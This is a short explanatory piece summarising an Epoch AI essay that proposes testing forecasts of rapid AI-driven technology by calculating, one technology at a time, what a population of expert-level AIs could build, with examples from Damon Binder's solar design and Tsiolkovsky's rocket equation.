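The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, quoted in Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), expects a vast population of superhuman AIs to invent spacecraft that approach the speed of light, or machines that build things molecule by molecule, within a few years. Epoch AI finds it plausible that AIs could quickly far surpass human experts once they automate AI research. But Cotra's forecast also assumes that a shortage of excellent workers is the main thing delaying these technologies, and Epoch AI says almost nobody has checked this assumption.

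It proposes to check one technology at a time:

1. Define the technology precisely, such as a probe that can land near another star and build copies of itself from local materials.
2. Make explicit assumptions about the AI workers, including how many there are, how fast they think and what robots or other equipment they control.
3. Estimate how long those workers would need, or what resources they would use.

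Forecasters can estimate whether a superintelligence could build a technology within a few years without knowing how it would think. They can start by calculating whether a billion AIs that match the best human experts could build it in that time. If they could, cleverer AIs could too. If they could not, forecasters would learn from the calculation what is holding them back.

Epoch AI knows of one public example, Damon Binder's design for a minimal solar power system in an economy with abundant robot labour. He found that the system could double in size in weeks. At one doubling a month, it would be about 4,000 times as large after a year. If the design is realistic, building things need not be slow once the first robots and factories exist, although real projects would also need land, raw materials and permission.

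Calculations of this kind have sometimes worked well. In 1903 the Russian scientist Konstantin Tsiolkovsky used an equation for rocket motion to show which fuels could take a rocket into space. In modern notation,

mass at launch ÷ final mass = e^(v/u)

where v is the speed the rocket must reach and u is the speed of its exhaust. Escaping the Earth's gravity takes about 11.2 kilometres per second. Gunpowder exhaust travels at about 1 kilometre per second, so each tonne that escapes would need about 73,000 tonnes at launch. With liquid hydrogen and oxygen, at about 4.4 kilometres per second, it would need about 13. These figures ignore air resistance and the fuel spent holding the rocket up against gravity, but they show why gunpowder was hopeless and liquid fuel was not.

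Epoch AI admits that it picked Tsiolkovsky's prediction as an example because it succeeded, and that many similar predictions may have failed. The first rocket reached space 41 years after his paper, following many engine tests and failed launches. More and faster engineers would surely have shortened that time, but by how much depends on how many tests they could have skipped.
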